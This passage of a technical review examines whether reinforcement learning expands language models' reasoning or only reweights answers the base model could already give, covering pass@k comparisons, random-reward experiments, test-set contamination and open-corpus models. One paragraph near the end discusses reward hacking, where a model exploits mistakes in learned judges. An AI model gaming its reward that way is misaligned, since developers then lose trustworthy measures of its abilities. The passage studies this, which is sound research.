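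Their form of RL is close to rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples. It ignores wrong answers and gives each correct one a weight of 1 divided by the share of correct answers for that puzzle. With eight answers, each correct one gets a weight of 4 if two are correct and 1 if all eight are. The total weight is 8 in both cases, so a puzzle the model rarely solves counts as much as an easy one, provided at least one answer is correct.

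The best mixed runs reached higher final accuracy than the best staged run and did better on puzzles larger than any in training. Blending more solutions into pretraining generally helped, but extending the separate stage beyond its best length reduced final accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed approach, because Song and colleagues chose the best from more mixed configurations than staged ones and averaged each result over only two seeds.

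Which method worked best also depended on the total compute budget. Mixing gave the best accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training did at intermediate ones. On puzzles of the sizes used in RL, staged training generally raised pass@16 more efficiently. On the larger unseen puzzles, mixing was better on both measures at almost every budget.

Before RL, Song and colleagues' staged model was more accurate than any of their mixed models on the new combinations at familiar sizes, but the best mixed models overtook it during RL. This complicates another of Bansal and colleagues' findings, that a model's pass@k before RL is a good guide to its pass@k afterwards. Bansal and colleagues mostly compared checkpoints from the same pretraining run, where a higher score usually means more training of the same kind, whereas Song and colleagues compared different ways of presenting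 the same solutions.

The puzzles provide only limited evidence about composition. Before RL, both kinds of model did worse on the new combinations than on the demonstrated patterns, but they could still have gotten some combinations right, and RL could have made those successes more reliable. In many of the mixed runs, the model also kept training on demonstrations of the separate operations during RL, so some of the later improvement may not have come from the reward.

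The benefit for general abilities is clearer. Before RL, all five mixed models did about as well as a model that had seen no puzzle solutions, both at predicting ordinary text and on five general tests. Even the staged model that forgot least did noticeably worse on both.

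## What carries over to large language models, and what cannot be tested in small ones

In the chess models, RL raised pass@1 much more than pass@16. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger version of this pattern in public language models. Given enough samples, the models solved more problems before RL than after it.

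### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue and colleagues took models that other groups had trained with RL and compared them with the same models before RL. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL models solved more problems when each model gave one answer per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of answers and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 answers per problem. Base models also overtook RL models at writing code and at solving mathematics problems with pictures. Most of the mathematics models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which describes their gains as "a genuine enhancement" and not a reranking of existing answers.

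Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1, while the number of problems solved within 256 samples fell by about seven. Three of the other RL algorithms tested finished slightly above the base model's pass@256. Most of the decline in pass@256 came later, as accuracy on new problems fell further behind accuracy on the training problems. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, the model had by then gone through its training set almost 29 times, so overtraining on a small set may explain part of the decline.

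The paper goes further and concludes that the base model already contained all the RL model's reasoning paths. On AIME 2024, one RL model solved 19 problems, and its base model solved all of those and four others. The other evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL model's answers to two AIME problems were about as predictable to the base model as the most typical of the base model's own answers. But an average can hide a decisive step that the base model is very unlikely to take. One token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 1.4%.

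Training a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) raised the whole pass@k curve, so the test can detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve.

### Longer training

ProRL, a method from NVIDIA, tests whether RL just needs longer training. It runs GRPO for a long time and periodically resets the reference model, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their Countdown model. Its developers argue that coverage grows except in fields where the base model was already well trained.

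*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, compared the problems that models solved before and after RL. It used up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some logic tasks.

| RL model | Solved before and after | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
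| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. A rarely solved problem can fall in either of the last two columns by chance, but chance should affect both columns about equally. Of the 48 problems that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the developers' argument and Zhang and colleagues' account of the edge of competence. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the models before and after training both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

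Lucky guesses make some of the losses hard to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. That is higher than the scores on AIME 2024 of both the model before RL (93.3%) and the first ProRL model (83.3%). RL also made the final answers less varied, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky guess. Guessing can't easily explain the crossing curves for code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

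ProRL also started from a model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison shows little about what prolonged RL would add to a model that has only been pretrained.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a review from February 2026, calls the dispute unresolved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a small result that supports amplification. After RL, a Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had not solved before, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. Since the teacher supplies the new reasoning,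 the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and doesn't show that reward alone expands coverage.

### One success in a million

The review also presents a theoretical argument that RL can only choose better among answers the base model already has, because it never introduces tokens from outside that model's distribution. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

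Probabilities of exactly zero come from the sampling settings, as they did in the rewrite grammar. In their tests, Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. This ruled out some answers that RL could find by sampling from the full distribution.

If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

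| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 1.6% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 3 million | 95% |

Even the largest test in *The Invisible Leash* would almost always count this problem as one the model cannot solve.

RL would also usually miss a correct answer that the model produces only once in a million attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, Yue and colleagues' 450 training steps produced about 461,000 answers, or 230 for each training problem. The chance of at least one success in 230 attempts is 0.02%. If all 2,000 problems were this hard, the whole run would have only a 37% chance of containing a correct answer. At a success rate of one in 10,000, it would contain about 46 correct answers.

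The odds improve if something raises the success rate during training, such as a teacher's hints or practice on easier problems that share some of the same steps. Such practice may have helped in the rewrite grammar.

### Random rewards and leaked test problems

Researchers have already misjudged what the reward does because they could not see the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

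Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the effect to leaked test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model completed the text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed no problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

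Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, with a reward based on how close its answer was to the correct one. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They also found that the official chat template lowered the base model's MATH-500 score. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score the model already had without the template.

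These findings weaken some of the evidence in the pass@k dispute. A base model that has memorised solutions to the test will do well at large k, so its pass@k curve may cross that of the RL-trained model even if RL improves reasoning on new problems. But Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing with Llama 3.1 8B, which showed far fewer signs of memorisation.

Leaked problems can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. After 3.9 trillion, accuracy started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, on more task-focused data, the average gain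 from random rewards rose to 26.8 points. That gain came from four of the eight runs, however, and at other mid-training checkpoints random rewards sometimes lowered accuracy.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two of these checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9. The difference must come from what each model had learned beforehand.

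Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the limits that PPO and GRPO place on each update. When a token's probability moves outside these limits, random rewards on average push it back. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. This favours tokens that were already likely, including those of memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as a full explanation and, according to *Checking the Checkers*, also finds the bias from these limits too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and limits.

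### What an open corpus can settle

Models with public pretraining data fall between small controlled models and large models whose data is undisclosed. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2, and later *Olmo 3* (2025), which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, as fully open models. Researchers can search the corpus for a test question or count how often a phrase appears, and they can run RL on checkpoints from before and after a dataset was added to training.

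Searching for a way of reasoning is much harder, because the same method can appear in different words, notation or subjects. Even matching individual problems takes judgement. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) audited 16 open RL datasets, totalling 1.67 million items, for overlap with six mathematics tests. Reviewers checked two sets of possible matches by hand and initially agreed on 89.4% of one set and 95.9% of the other. To show that a procedure never appeared in trillions of tokens, researchers would need a definition of it that a program could apply to ordinary text. Such definitions exist for the macros in the rewrite grammar, but not for most kinds of reasoning in web text.

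Even when a model's pretraining corpus is public, later training stages can introduce the influence of undisclosed data. Before its main RL run, Olmo 3 was trained to favor answers from a 32B Qwen3 model over answers from a much smaller one, and this stage improved pass@k on AIME. A method that appears after RL could therefore come from Qwen. Running RL directly on the base model removes this possibility.

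*The Invisible Leash* includes an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. After RL, the model solved 83 mathematics problems it hadn't solved before, but failed on 104 it had previously solved. The 83 made up 10% of the problems it solved after RL, compared with at most 2% for the models in the table above. The test used only 256 samples per problem, so rare successes before RL were easier to miss. Because OLMo 2's pretraining corpus is open, researchers could at least check whether it contained the 83 problems or close variants.

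### Where small experiments stop being a guide

Model size can change a result. Zhao and colleagues' models preferred a different answer format at 1B parameters than at 150M, and the collapse that Li and colleagues found in small transformers did not occur in Qwen3. Larger models may also lose less coverage. In *The Invisible Leash*, the 1.5B models kept 93–94% of the problems they had solved before RL, the 7B models 97–98% and the 14B models 99%. However, these models also differed in their training.

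Researchers usually pretrain small models on little besides the task they later test, so RL has few unused abilities to draw out. An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that large models have many. They replaced the questions in the RL prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised an OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model pretrained on only one kind of puzzle may have no comparable ability that a general instruction could draw out.

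The from-scratch experiments mostly grade answers with exact rules. Developers of large models also use learned judges, as in Olmo 3's chat training. These judges make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* explains that a model can exploit a mistake only if it can produce an answer that triggers it. In one of the studies it reviews, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size. The absence of reward hacking in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a more capable model won't do it.

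Answers in the small experiments are also short. They were limited to 256 tokens in the rewrite-grammar task and 2,048 in the word problems, while Olmo 3's reasoning models can write 32,000. None of the from-scratch tasks let the model act, see the result and try again. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL with this kind of interaction could generate new experience. An error message or a test result gives the model information that was not in its pretraining, and the reweighting rules do not account for it. Yue and colleagues did not test this either, because their models also answer in a single turn.

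The length of the RL run also matters, and more steps can help or hurt. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a run seemed to have levelled off, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In *The Invisible Leash*, 300 steps of RL lowered a 1.5B model's pass@256 on olympiad problems from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, the same model first gained coverage and then lost it. Among the small experiments, macros in the rewrite grammar became more common only after about 5,000 iterations, so a run as short as Yue and colleagues' might not have shown this increase.

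### The case for small models

The argument over random rewards shows why controlled experiments are useful despite these limitations. Nobody outside Alibaba can remove the leaked problems from Qwen's pretraining data and train the model again. But an experimenter could pretrain two copies of a small transformer on the same corpus, adding the test problems to the data for only one, and then train both with random rewards. If only the copy that had seen the test problems improved, contamination would be the cause in that setting.

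Comparisons between released models rarely isolate a cause in this way. *The Invisible Leash* acknowledges that its results reflect complete training recipes, and that matched experiments would be needed to find out which component makes a model gain or lose the ability to solve particular problems. By contrast, Abdulsalam and colleagues could vary how often contractions followed one another, and Zhang and colleagues could vary the difficulty of the RL problems while starting from the same base model.

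Small models also make it practical to repeat experiments. Mao and colleagues trained with random rewards eight times from the same checkpoint. Four runs produced large gains and the other four little or none, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Li and colleagues ran their main experiment 48 times. By contrast, one pass over the RL data for Olmo 3 took seven days on five multi-GPU servers, even after the developers had made training much faster.

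A cause that matters in a small transformer may be too weak to matter in a large one. Tests on public models can check whether the predicted result also occurs at a larger scale, as Tsilivis and colleagues did with Llama and Abdulsalam and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B. But when the pretraining data is hidden, the result may have more than one explanation.
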